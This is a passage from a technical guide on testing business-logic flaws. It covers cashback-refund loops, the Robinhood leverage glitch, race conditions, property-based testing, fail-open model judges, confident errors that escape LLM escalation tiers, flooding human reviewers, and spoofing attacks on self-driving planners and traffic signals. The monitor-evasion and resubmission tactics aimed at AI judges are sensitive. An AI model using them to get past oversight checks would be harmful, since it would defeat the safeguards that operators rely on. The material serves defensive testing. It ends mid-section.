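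Suppose the refund shop starts paying 5% cashback. A customer orders goods for $200, receives $10 in cashback, withdraws it, and returns the goods for a full refund. The refund equals the price paid, so it breaks none of the shop's five invariants, but the customer keeps the $10. Repeating this 1,000 times makes $10,000, and the customer needs only $200 to start because each refund pays for the next order.

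Rashid and Rath of the University of Tulsa tried this for *Refunded but Rewarded* (April 2026), using six of their own card accounts and purchases under $50. They used only ordinary functions: buying something, redeeming the reward and returning the goods. They refer to each card issuer by a letter.

| Issuer | When the customer can use the reward | What the issuer does after a refund |
|---|---|---|
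| A | Minutes or hours after the purchase settles | Nothing |
| B | At the end of the billing period | Nothing, if the refund comes in a later period |
| C | Shortly after the purchase settles | Deducts the reward at once |
| D and E | At the end of the billing period | Deducts the reward at the end of the period |
| F | Within days of the purchase | Deducts the reward at the end of the period |

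Issuer A's system didn't deduct rewards for refunded purchases. Issuer B calculated rewards at the end of each billing period and then treated them as final. Many shops accept returns for 30 days, so a customer could buy goods in one period, return them in the next and keep the reward. The other four issuers let the reward balance fall below zero and deducted the shortfall from later rewards.

Issuer A paid at most about $50 in cashback a month, so one account could repeat the $200 example five times a month, and 1,000 repetitions would take almost 17 years. Rashid and Rath calculate that an issuer could lose $6 million a year if 1% of a million customers each took the full $600, but they measured neither number. The six accounts that the researchers happened to hold show that the flaw exists in real products, but can't show how common it is. Issuer A confirmed in January 2026 that it already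 knew about the flaw.

*Refunded but Rewarded* proposes two invariants. If *B* is the customer's reward balance and *R* is everything the customer has already redeemed, then for a simple 5% programme:

*B* + *R* ≤ 0.05 × (purchases − refunds)

The other invariant sets a deadline, requiring the system to restore this inequality within a fixed time after every refund. Four procedures enforce the two rules:

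1. When a purchase settles, store its original reward permanently.
2. After a refund, deduct the same fraction of that original reward, even if the balance becomes negative.
3. Refuse any withdrawal that would take the balance below zero.
4. At the end of each billing period, process late refunds for earlier purchases, then block withdrawals for a week or two.

When a customer returns goods in parts, the system should calculate each deduction from the original reward. If a $100 purchase earned a $5 reward, two refunds of $40 should each remove $2. A system that calculated the second deduction from the remaining $3 would remove only $1.20.

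Rashid and Rath give a partly formal proof that the procedures work, assuming among other things that every refund reaches the reward system and that nobody can close an account while in debt. But their inequality counts a debt as already repaid. After a $10 withdrawal and a full refund, *B* is −10 and *R* is 10, so the sum is zero and the invariant holds even though the customer keeps the $10. They point out that Issuer F's customers can do this by abandoning the card. The same trick should work on Issuers C, D and E, which they rate as fully robust. To rule it out, an owner has to hold cashback until the return period ends, which also delays it for honest customers.

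### Borrowed money that counted as the customer's own

In 2019, customers of the American brokerage Robinhood exploited a similar accounting error. They bought shares partly with money borrowed from Robinhood, then sold call options on those shares (Los Angeles Times, *Robinhood traders discovered a glitch that gave them 'infinite leverage'*, 2019). A call option gives its buyer the right to purchase the shares at a fixed price.

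Suppose a customer deposits $2,000, borrows $2,000, buys shares for $4,000 and sells an option on them for $3,000. The customer may then have to sell the shares for less than they are worth, an obligation that roughly cancels out the $3,000. The customer's own capital is therefore still about $2,000. Robinhood's system added the $3,000 to that capital and offered to lend more based on the $5,000 total. The customer could then repeat the cycle with a larger sum.

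One trader reportedly built a $1 million position from a $4,000 deposit. Another turned $2,000 into $50,000 of buying power and lost it on Apple options. These stories came from a forum where traders were trying to outdo each other. According to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Back in Washington's Crosshairs After Leverage Glitch* (2019), about 20 customers used the flaw and losses totaled less than $100,000. Business Insider's *The jig is up* reported that Robinhood restricted the accounts and said it had made a permanent fix.

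A tester could have caught the error at the first sale by checking the invariant that selling an option never raises the seller's own capital. A test that checked only whether each trade was permitted would have passed, because Robinhood allowed customers to borrow and to sell options.

### Skipped steps and simultaneous requests

AutoGPT, a platform for running AI agents, charges users credits for each block of work. Before version 0.6.59, it checked a user's credits only when the block ran as part of a larger workflow. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45023* (2026), anyone who called a block directly through the external interface skipped the check and could run the block without limit for free.

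To find such gaps, the tester lists the checks that must come before each action, then tries to reach the action by every route on the map. PortSwigger recommends sending requests out of order by skipping steps, repeating them or returning to earlier ones. For example, a website may ask for a password on one page and a code on the next without checking that the user entered the code.

Requests that arrive together can also interfere with each other. Suppose the owner allows payouts of up to $200 per order without review, and a customer files two $200 claims for the same $400 order at the same moment. For each claim, the code reads the order's payout total before it has recorded the other payment. Both reads return $0, so the code pays out $400 without review.

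Sending many requests at once may not reveal this race, because the gap between reading and recording can be only milliseconds long. A more reliable test pauses one claim just after the code reads the total, runs the other claim to the end, and then resumes the first. The shop should pay only one of the two claims automatically.

The usual fix is a lock, which makes one request wait until the other has finished. The lock has to cover everything the limit covers, so a separate lock for each claim wouldn't protect a limit on the whole order. Rashid and Rath assume that the system handles refunds for the same purchase one at a time, but the monthly cap on cashback covers many purchases. They argue that simultaneous refunds could at worst make the cap too strict. But two purchases that settle at the same time could exceed the cap unless the system also handles them one at a time.

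### What OWASP's list and CWE-841 offer

MITRE's *CWE-841* entry covers steps that someone skips, interrupts, or takes out of order or too late. NVD lists the AutoGPT flaw under this entry.

OWASP's Business Logic Abuse Top 10 is more specific, but it has two versions with different numbering. The table uses both the June 2025 list in SecurityBrief UK's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025) and the later one in Wallarm's *OWASP Top 10 Business Logic Abuse*. Matching the categories to these flaws takes some judgment.

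| Flaw | June 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The customer skips a step | Class 4: Sequential State Bypass | BLA6: Missing Transition Validation |
| A benefit outlives its reason | Class 1: Lifecycle & Orphaned Transitions Flaws | No close match |
| Two requests race | Class 9: Race Condition and Concurrency Issues | BLA2: Concurrent Workflow Order Bypass |
| The customer repeats a request too often | Class 8: Replays of Idempotency Operations | BLA1: Action Limit Overrun |

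Paying a particular refund should be idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. "Number 7" refers to a badly checked transition in the older list and an exhausted resource quota in the newer one, so a report that gives only the number is ambiguous. The cashback study uses the older numbers.

The categories prompt abuse cases and give testers a shared vocabulary, but testers can't learn from them that this shop's cashback depends on the customer keeping the goods. They also offer little guidance on repairs. Rashid and Rath place the flaws at Issuers A, B and F under CWE-841, but A needs to add code that responds to refunds, while B needs to apply refunds to earlier billing periods. MITRE notes that its catalogue represents flaws in business processes and sequences less well than flaws such as poor input checking.

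### Let a program choose the sequence

Novikov (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Business Logic Abuse*, describes business logic as a set of states and the transitions between them. Stateful property-based testing uses the same idea to search for bad sequences automatically. For the refund shop, it works as follows:

1. The tester writes a small model of the shop's state, which here means a few lines of code that track what each customer has paid, received in refunds, earned in cashback and withdrawn.
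2. The tester lists the possible actions and when each is valid. A customer can't return goods before buying them, for example.
3. The program starts a fresh test copy of the shop and performs valid actions in random order, with random amounts.
4. After every action, it checks the invariants and compares the shop's records with the model.
5. If a check fails, the program shrinks the sequence. It removes actions or reduces amounts, runs the shorter version, and keeps any change that still produces the failure.

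Shrinking matters because failures found by random testing contain a lot of irrelevant detail. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* by Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026) gives an example of a failing input with 31 parts, only one of which was needed to cause the failure. Shrinking usually stops when every simplification it tries makes the failure disappear, so a shorter failing sequence may exist.

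Suppose a developer has repaired the cashback flaw by deducting the reward after a refund, but the code never lets the balance fall below zero. A random run might fail after a dozen purchases, withdrawals and returns. Shrinking could reduce it to three actions:

| Action | Cashback allowed | In the account | Withdrawn | 5% invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy goods for $200 | $10 | $10 | $0 | Holds |
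| Withdraw $10 | $10 | $0 | $10 | Holds |
| Return the goods for $200 | $0 | $0 | $10 | Broken |

A test that only bought and returned the goods would pass, because the shop could still deduct the $10 from the account. The test has to include the withdrawal to expose the remaining flaw.

Checking only the final records can miss violations. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Some of the violations they looked for involved sequences of actions, such as an agent giving several compensation certificates for one incident. About 60% of the runs that broke a rule left no sign of it in the final records. For example, the records may not show that an agent made a change without first getting the customer's confirmation.

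After each step, the program should inspect both the agent's actions and the records, because checking the actions alone can miss errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed the checks, but the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The tester should use a stand-in model with fixed answers for these runs. If the real model's answer changes between runs, the program may discard a shorter sequence that would have revealed the fault.

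### What random sequences miss

*Rule Based Stateful Testing*, a guide to the Python testing library Hypothesis, shows a faulty program that fails only after a 13-step sequence, which its author admits he would never have thought of. The guide also claims that the method can guarantee that every combination of operations works. That claim is too strong because a passing test checks only the states it reached, as *How Far Must a Test Explore?* (2026) explains. If ten actions are equally likely at each step, the chance that a particular sequence comes next is 1 in 1,000 for three actions and 1 in a million for six.

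Running the test more times won't reveal a flaw that depends on something the model leaves out. For example, the test would find Issuer B's flaw only if the model included "end the billing period" as an action.

The shop's test copy doesn't contain limits that another company enforces, such as a bank's rules on the cashback it pays. The test might show a profit of $10,000 that the bank would cap at $50 a month, or pass because the tester assumed a deduction that the bank never makes. The bank's published terms help, but making a small purchase and return on a real account, with permission, gives better evidence.

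### Repeating a request until the system approves it

A model whose answers vary gives people a reason to ask again. Let *p* be the chance that the system approves a false claim on one try. The chance of a refusal is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one approval = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05, ten tries give a 40% chance of approval, 14 give just over 50%, and 50 give 92%. This breaks none of the shop's invariants, because the model does return 0.80 or more on the successful try.

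Repeated tries of the same claim often aren't independent. Suppose one false claim in ten is borderline and succeeds half the time, while the other nine never succeed. The average chance of success on one try is 5%. If every claim had that chance on each try, about 40% would succeed at least once in ten tries. Here only about 10% would, because almost all the borderline claims would succeed and none of the others would.

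Banerjee and colleagues' results show this kind of dependence, although they measured completed tasks, not false approvals. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.5% of 555 tasks over three rounds. If every task had an 85.5% chance of being completed in each round, the system would have completed about 63% of them in all three rounds. It completed 78% in all three, because some tasks were consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

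An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from each refusal and changing the wording or the photo. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of approval on try *i* after all earlier tries have failed, the chance of at least one approval in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This more general formula doesn't assume that the tries are independent.

To measure the risk, a tester can submit the same false claims many times to a test copy of the system that uses the real model, and record the results for each claim separately. Fifty refusals in a row don't prove that the system will never approve a claim. If the tries are independent, a claim with a 5.8% chance of approval per try would still be refused all 50 times about one time in 20.

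The shop can limit the damage by storing its refusal and repeating it when the customer resubmits an unchanged claim. A claim with new evidence should go to a person, since an honest customer may have taken a clearer photo. To test this rule, the tester files the same claim three times, with a stand-in model set to return 0.40 twice and then 0.90. The shop should refuse the claim each time. The tester then repeats the test with a new photo on the third try. That claim should go to a reviewer and not be paid automatically.

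## Test what happens when the model fails or is unsure

The tests so far cover only cases where the model returns a usable answer. But the provider's service may go down, a request may take too long, or the reply may arrive garbled, and the refund shop's three rules don't cover any of these cases. The rules also send middling scores to a person without checking that anyone is free to review them. Attackers can exploit both gaps, and sometimes they can cause the failure themselves.

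A fail-open system lets an action go ahead when a check is missing, broken or late, while a fail-closed system stops or refuses it. If the refund shop fails open, a customer with a false claim only has to make the model call fail, perhaps with a photo so large that the call times out, or wait for an outage. If the shop fails closed, the same trick won't get them a refund, but someone who wants to hurt the shop can use it to delay honest customers' refunds. The right choice depends on which mistake does more harm, which is why a fire exit should unlock when the power fails and a bank vault should stay locked.

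### When an error becomes an approval

Li and colleagues counted 84 routing and escalation flaws, and in 77 of them the application continued even though the model's judgment had failed or was unavailable.

One application asked a model to judge each command before running it. When the model's provider rejected the application's credentials, the model never received the command and returned no judgment, so the application called a function that warned the user. That function also returned "allow", which meant the application could delete a file without the confirmation it normally required. A test with a working provider would not have reached the faulty function.

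A default value can do the same damage. Li and colleagues give the example of a shared software library that returns a low risk score when the model gives no judgment, which could expose every application that uses it. Whether a default is safe depends on what the model is asked. A default of 0 refuses the claim if the refund shop asks for the probability that the claim is genuine, but may lead to payment if the shop asks for the probability of fraud.

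How the rules are written matters too. Many programming languages have a special value, "not a number", for the result of a failed calculation, and checking whether it is above or below a threshold always returns false. Under the shop's rules, such a score is neither below 0.50 nor at least 0.80, so the claim goes to a person. If a developer had shortened the rules to "refuse below 0.80, otherwise pay", the shop would pay the claim.

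These mistakes also occur in software without AI. OWASP's 2025 top ten includes them under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*). Among the 1,089 vulnerabilities that developers had started to fix, Li and colleagues found 295 where the work included better failure handling, such as a cautious default or human review.

### Cars that stopped for boxes beside the road

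Driving software usually reacts to doubt by slowing down or stopping, so an attacker may be able to block a road by creating doubt. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) searched for harmless objects that would do this. The researchers tested two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, and focused on the part that chooses actions such as driving on, stopping and changing lanes. In both, this part consisted of rules written by programmers. The researchers gave it the true position and size of every object, which ruled out recognition errors.

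They first had to define a needless stop, because a car should stop for a box in its lane. They wrote "planning invariants", each of which names a driving situation, sets conditions on the surrounding objects, and states what the car should keep doing. The conditions came from common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook. For following a lane, if *O* is the set of objects around the car, the invariant is roughly:

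(every object in *O* stays out of the car's way) ⇒ the car doesn't stop

A car that stops for a box beside the lane, or for a pedestrian on the pavement who shows no intention of crossing, has stopped needlessly.

The researchers' tool, PlanFuzz, searches for violations as follows:

1. It starts from a recorded moment in a simulated drive during which the car behaves normally.
2. It adds objects at random, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other vehicles.
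3. It moves any object that breaks the invariant's conditions to the nearest permitted place. A box in the lane, for example, moves to just outside it.
4. It runs the planning code and measures how close the code came to the forbidden decision.
5. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process.

The measurement in step 4 guides the search. PlanFuzz reads the numbers that the code compares, because the final decision is only "drive" or "stop" and doesn't show whether moving a box helped. For example, if the code stops the car when the free width is less than the car's width, the difference between the two widths shows how close the test came to stopping the car.

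Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres clear of every static object. With a box just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, it calculated a free width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car was 2.11 metres wide, so the code treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car would stop permanently. Autoware kept 1.2 metres clear, so the boxes could be more than 80 centimetres outside a lane of the same width and still stop the car.

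PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, and one could trigger an emergency stop. The ninth let a driver following close behind keep the car from changing lanes, so it might never reach its destination. In one Apollo case, the car stopped at a four-way stop sign and waited for two parked bicycles to go first.

PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw again from starting points where it had already succeeded. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. PlanFuzz took about 4.5 times as long without the measurement in step 4, and about 3.6 times as long without the correction in step 3.

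Wan and colleagues also ran three attacks in a full simulator, where the Autoware car was still stopped in front of the boxes after about 30 minutes. They then drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a parking lot, with a cardboard box and a trash can beside the lane, and fed the sensor recordings to Autoware. Autoware's output was to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw didn't depend on the simulator, but the researchers had no access to commercial robotaxi companies' private software.

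Probably only one of the nine flaws was a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberate caution, and fixing them by reducing the safety margins might cause crashes. Wan and colleagues suggest shrinking the margins at low speed but didn't implement this. Their method also misses flaws that appear only on road layouts absent from the recordings.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 and traced 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests to 15 causes. It checked for collisions, failed missions and immobility, defined as standing still beyond a time limit without parking. In one case, the car recalculated its route just after its front had crossed the line at a stop sign. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine could remove this wall. After the route changed, the software no longer used that routine, so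 the car never moved again. A time limit is easier to write than a planning invariant and catches stops that nobody foresaw, but someone has to check whether each stop was reasonable.

The same weakness affects robots that respond to speech. According to *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), a short phrase such as "stop immediately" can halt such a robot. Filtering out such phrases would defeat the attack, but the robot would also ignore a worker shouting a real warning. Testers should therefore find out, for every fail-closed rule, who can trigger the stop and what ends it.

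### Confident errors that no reviewer sees

Escalation, which *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises as "accept when confident, escalate when unsure", offers a way between failing open and failing closed. For a yes/no question with probability *p*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, define confidence as

*c* = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

With a threshold of τ = 0.93, cases with *p* between 0.07 and 0.93 go to a second, stronger judge. The refund shop's band, from 0.50 up to 0.80, works the same way but isn't symmetrical.

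The band does not catch confident errors. Lee and colleagues used Jev to judge whether AI-written responses were harmful, with τ = 0.93. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 (11.2%) as harmless, so these would not have gone to the second judge. Raising τ to 0.99 cut this share to 1.9% but sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

Even a very strict confidence threshold can miss errors. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), an open model rated the severity of a security incident as 3 with a confidence of 1.0, although the reference rating was 4. The confidence that a language model states in words can be an even weaker guide. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), this stated confidence averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions.

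Sending every case to a stronger model may not help either, because both models can make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues had people identify ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. No other language model they tried caught more than one of the ten.

Such errors are especially likely when an attack is new. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied a system in which a fast model reads every request to a website. The model can close the request as harmless, raise an alert, or escalate it to a slower examination. A closed request reaches the website with no further check. The researchers removed one family of attacks at a time from both the training data and the data used to set thresholds, then measured how many attacks of that family the model escalated. They let it escalate about 5% of harmless requests.

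The clearest failure involved path traversal, in which an attacker tries to read files outside the folders a website means to share. ModernBERT, a language model the researchers trained to detect attacks, escalated 99.8% of these requests when its training data included path traversal and 55.4% when it didn't. Across ten training runs without path traversal, the model gave 37% to 60% of these requests a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. Jev and Clef, a typed decision model from Cloudflare, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but their makers haven't disclosed the training data, which may include these well-known attacks.

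A refund shop can copy this test by removing every "empty box" claim from the data used to train the model and set its thresholds, then counting how many such claims reach a reviewer. The shop can also send reviewers a small random sample of the claims that the system decided with confidence. This takes staff time, but reviewers may notice a trick that the model always gets wrong.

### Flooding the reviewers

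An attacker can also aim for the band on purpose. If reviewers can handle *C* cases per second and the system escalates a share *e* of the attacker's requests, the attacker fills their time with *C*/*e* requests per second. Kisielewicz and colleagues worked this out for a slow tier that handles ten requests per second:

| Harmless requests sent | Share escalated | Requests per second needed |
|---|---|---|
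| Ordinary ones, at the 5% limit | 5% | 200 |
| Ones that happen to resemble attacks, to Jev | About 10% | 99 |
| Ones with 3,000 characters of padding, to Jev | 43% | 23 |
| Ones with 3,000 characters of padding, to Clef | 97% | 10 |

A 5% limit on escalation therefore protects reviewers only while traffic stays ordinary. Blocking very long requests would stop the padding but also refuse 7% of the distinct legitimate requests in the recorded traffic.

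Suppose the refund shop's staff can review 400 claims a day and normally receive 300. One morning, an attacker files 1,000 extra false claims for $60 each, all of which score between 0.50 and 0.80. If the staff pick claims at random from the 1,300, they leave about 900 undecided by evening, roughly 692 from the attacker and 208 from honest customers. What happens next depends on the timeout rule:

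| Rule for claims still undecided that evening | Attacker's 692 claims | Honest customers' 208 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The shop loses about $41,500 | Paid without review |
| Refuse | Refused | Refused without review |
| Pay if the score is at least 0.65, otherwise refuse | The shop pays those that reach 0.65 | Some paid, some refused |
| Keep waiting | Still in the queue | Still in the queue |

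The first rule fails open and breaks the shop's third invariant, which forbids automatic payment below 0.80. The third rule breaks it too, and an attacker who discovers the lower threshold can aim for it. Refusing costs the shop no money that evening, but it lets a stranger cancel other people's refunds. A developer might argue that refusing satisfies the fifth invariant, which requires a person to decide every claim that the system doesn't settle "under its rules", because the timeout is one of those rules. The owner should reword the invariant to close that loophole.

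Waiting is the safest choice here, but only for a short attack. If the staff take the oldest claims first, they finish the day's 1,300 claims on the fourth day and keep the five-day promise. If the attacker files 1,000 claims every day, some claims from the third day miss the deadline. The tester can add a flood to a normal day's claims in the test copy, have stand-in reviewers make 400 decisions a day, and record how long honest customers wait.

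Reviewers can be overwhelmed without any attacker. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, but the surge of requests caused a backlog, and delayed replies added to the traffic jams. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025), because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the load on reviewers, but it probably also means that people check fewer crossings.

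Research on typed decision models has paid little attention to this limit. Of the 28 early studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, only two planned to send uncertain cases to people, and one of those did not test this step in its evaluation. Tang and Zheng recommend that any study of such a system state how much human review it allows for.

### Force each failure in advance

Fault injection means causing failures deliberately to see how a system reacts. Here the stand-in model delays its reply, returns an error or sends nonsense. The tester writes down the required result of each fault beforehand, because it is easy to accept whatever the system does as reasonable afterwards. For a $60 claim in the refund shop, the list could look like this:

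| Forced fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't reply in time | One more attempt, then a person |
| The provider refuses the request | No automatic payment, and an alert to the staff |
| The reply is a word, 1.7 or "not a number" | A person |
| A reply of 0.95 arrives after a reviewer has refused the claim | No payment |
| The refund record is unavailable | No automatic payment |
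| The provider is down all day | Hold new claims and submit them again when it returns |

The expected result for an outage differs from that for a single timeout because staff can review only 400 claims a day. Suppose the shop receives 3,000 claims a day, and the system normally settles 2,700 of them. If every failed call sent its claim to a person, a one-day outage would send staff all 3,000. Even if they took the oldest first, they would not finish that day's claims until the eighth day. Anyone able to cause an outage could then flood the reviewers without filing a claim. Holding the claims until the service returns avoids this, provided it returns soon enough for the shop to meet its five-day limit.

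Li and colleagues also suggest injecting wrong judgments. If the stand-in returns 0.99 for false claims of different sizes, the $200 limit should still hold. The payments made below that limit show how much confident errors can cost.

Real failures are often less clear-cut than forced ones. A provider may answer only half of the requests, or answer all of them slowly, so the tester should vary the share of failed calls as well as the type of fault. Kisielewicz and colleagues advise operators to decide in advance what happens when a hosted model fails, although they didn't test outages themselves. The tester should also keep monitoring the system after the fault ends. Staff may switch off a check to get through an outage, and if nobody switches it back on, the system stays open to attack after the model recovers.

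## Test manipulation by groups and fake participants

Some systems base their decisions on what many people do. A map app treats a cluster of slow phones as a traffic jam, a music service divides royalties by what listeners play, and a trading program raises its price when people buy. An attacker who invents participants, or controls enough real ones, can change the outcome for everyone else. Strategic classification doesn't cover this because it models people who change their own features to improve a decision about themselves.

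### One false car at a traffic light

The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, a traffic-signal controller that relies on the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied how much harm an attacker could do with a single car. They assumed that digital signatures stopped the attacker from posing as other cars, so the attacker could only put a false position or speed into correctly signed messages, perhaps while parked at a nearby gas station.

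I-SIG plans green time as follows:

1. It estimates when each car will reach the stop line and which of the intersection's eight signals the car needs.
2. It enters the cars in a table with a row for each arrival time, from 0 to 130 seconds, and a column for each signal.
3. It plans in stages. In each stage, half of the signals can get one green each, between a minimum and a maximum length.
4. It picks the plan that leaves the fewest cars unserved. If several plans tie, it picks the one with the least total delay.
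5. It applies the green times for the first stage, then plans again.

Step 4 first minimises *U*, the number of cars left unserved, and then *D*, the total delay, so it will accept any increase in delay to serve one more car. I-SIG planned only two stages by default, so each signal got at most one green per plan, and any car that missed it counted as unserved. If the plan reached far enough ahead, a late car could wait for its signal's next green, and this priority would do little harm.

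Suppose 12 cars can clear a signal in 20 seconds while 30 cars wait on the cross street. An attacker then sends a false message reporting a thirteenth car that will arrive in 45 seconds. If the maximum green time allows it, I-SIG keeps the signal green for 25 more seconds, which delays the 30 waiting cars by a total of 750 seconds.

Chen and colleagues tried all 1,048 possible combinations of false arrival time and signal on 873 moments of simulated traffic. The most harmful message increased total delay in 99.9% of those moments, by an average of 68.1%. This more than cancels I-SIG's benefit. If ordinary signals cause 100 minutes of delay, I-SIG reduces it to 73.4 minutes, and the attack raises it to 123.4 (73.4 × 1.681). An attacker who understood the cause needed about four tries per plan to do almost as much damage, and a laptop could run them in time.

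I-SIG's developers limited planning to two stages because the system has to finish planning within the shortest green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and planning three stages took the roadside computer more than three seconds. In ordinary traffic, planning two stages caused only 6.5% more delay than planning five, so a test without an attacker would have supported the limit. But the most harmful message increased delay by 68.1% with two stages, compared with 11.5% with five.

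### A queue of cars that do not exist

Faster roadside computers would allow more stages but would not fix a second flaw. Until at least 95% of cars broadcast messages, which could take 25 to 30 years, I-SIG has to estimate where the other cars are. In each lane, it finds the farthest stopped car that broadcasts and assumes that the lane is full from there to the stop line, with one car every 6.56 metres. One false report of a stopped car 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 30 nonexistent cars to its estimate.

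Chen and colleagues tested this attack in a simulation of a real intersection, using traffic they counted from an hour of video. They sent a false report each time I-SIG planned the signal timing. With five-stage planning and 25% to 75% of cars broadcasting, total delay rose by 133% to 193%. Left-turning cars overflowed their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight ahead. During the jam in one run, about 22% of cars on one road needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

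Under the same conditions, the late-car attack on two-stage planning raised delay by only 46% to 64%. Fixing the first flaw could therefore make the intersection more vulnerable, because a longer plan lets I-SIG postpone the same real cars repeatedly.

Signatures can't prevent either attack, because they show which car sent a message, not whether its contents are true. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the messages with data from sensors that the attacker doesn't control, such as detectors buried at the stop line. Shen, Wan and colleagues later developed this approach in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

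I-SIG had problems in Tampa, Florida, that were unrelated to security. According to the Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3 Comprehensive Transition Plan* (2021), more than 90% of cars would have had to broadcast for it to work well. Signals also got stuck between phases, and the team struggled to measure queues. The authority stopped using I-SIG and considered a newer version running in Madison, Wisconsin. Balke and Simek (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, confirm that I-SIG was never fully operational in the trial's third phase, though work was to continue in a fourth. The authority says the trial has since ended, with 1,100 commuter cars equipped.

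A person can also fake a traffic jam with ordinary phones. In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones running Google Maps along a nearly empty street, and the map showed a traffic jam. The phones were real and moving slowly, but they weren't in separate cars. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many participants.

### A price that rose after every purchase

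In 2007, two Norwegian day traders independently found a way to make a trading program pay too much for shares. They were Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers. It offered all day to buy certain rarely traded shares on the Oslo exchange and to sell them at a higher price, and was meant to earn the difference.

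Norway's supreme court (Norges Høyesterett) describes a trading program's pricing rule in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). After each purchase, the program raised both its buying and its selling price, no matter how many shares were bought, so buying a few shares could push up the price of a large block. The traders bought a block, made several small purchases, and then sold everything back.

The judgment doesn't give the prices, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the program will buy or sell up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade. At the start, it will buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100.

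| Trader's action | Program's next buying price | Program's next selling price | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares at 100 | 100 | 101 | −100,000 |
| Buys 10 at 101 | 101 | 102 | −101,010 |
| Buys 10 at 102 | 102 | 103 | −102,030 |
| Buys 10 at 103 | 103 | 104 | −103,060 |
| Buys 10 at 104 | 104 | 105 | −104,100 |
| Sells 1,000 at 104 | 103 | 104 | −100 |
| Sells 40 at 103 | 102 | 103 | +4,020 |

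The trader ends with no shares and a profit of 4,020 kroner before fees. If the program moved its prices only after someone had traded all 1,000 shares on offer, the small purchases would have no effect. The trader could still buy three full blocks at 100, 101 and 102, but would sell them back at 102, 101 and 100 and gain nothing.

A random sequence of trades against a test copy of the program could have exposed the flaw. The invariant to check is that, if nothing else in the market changes, a trader who deals only with the program and ends with the same number of shares never makes a profit. As in the Robinhood case, checking each trade separately would have missed the flaw.

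The two traders made modest gross gains, one 243,000 kroner from 42 episodes and the other 156,442 kroner from 30. Few other people traded these shares, and the traders usually finished within minutes, before anyone could disturb the pattern. Other investors could mistake the small purchases for demand from several buyers, because they could see which broker had handled a trade but not which customer had made it.

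A court in Oslo convicted both men in October 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the supreme court upheld the acquittals on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

All the judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of the ban on market manipulation, since they sent misleading signals and created artificial prices. But the majority concluded, with some doubt, that the law wasn't meant to punish them. The men had traded openly, given no false information and had little potential to harm the market. Their trades had also led Timber Hill to drop an irrational pricing rule. The majority added that a company may reasonably accept some such losses as a cost of automation.

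The minority objected that the men aimed only to profit from prices they had distorted. A human trader would soon have noticed such losses and stopped, but the program repeated its mistake for months. The minority thought the men should have told the regulator. A program's owner can't count on criminal law to make up for a bad pricing rule, but such a close decision about two small traders doesn't permit larger ones to do the same.

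### Listeners who were not there

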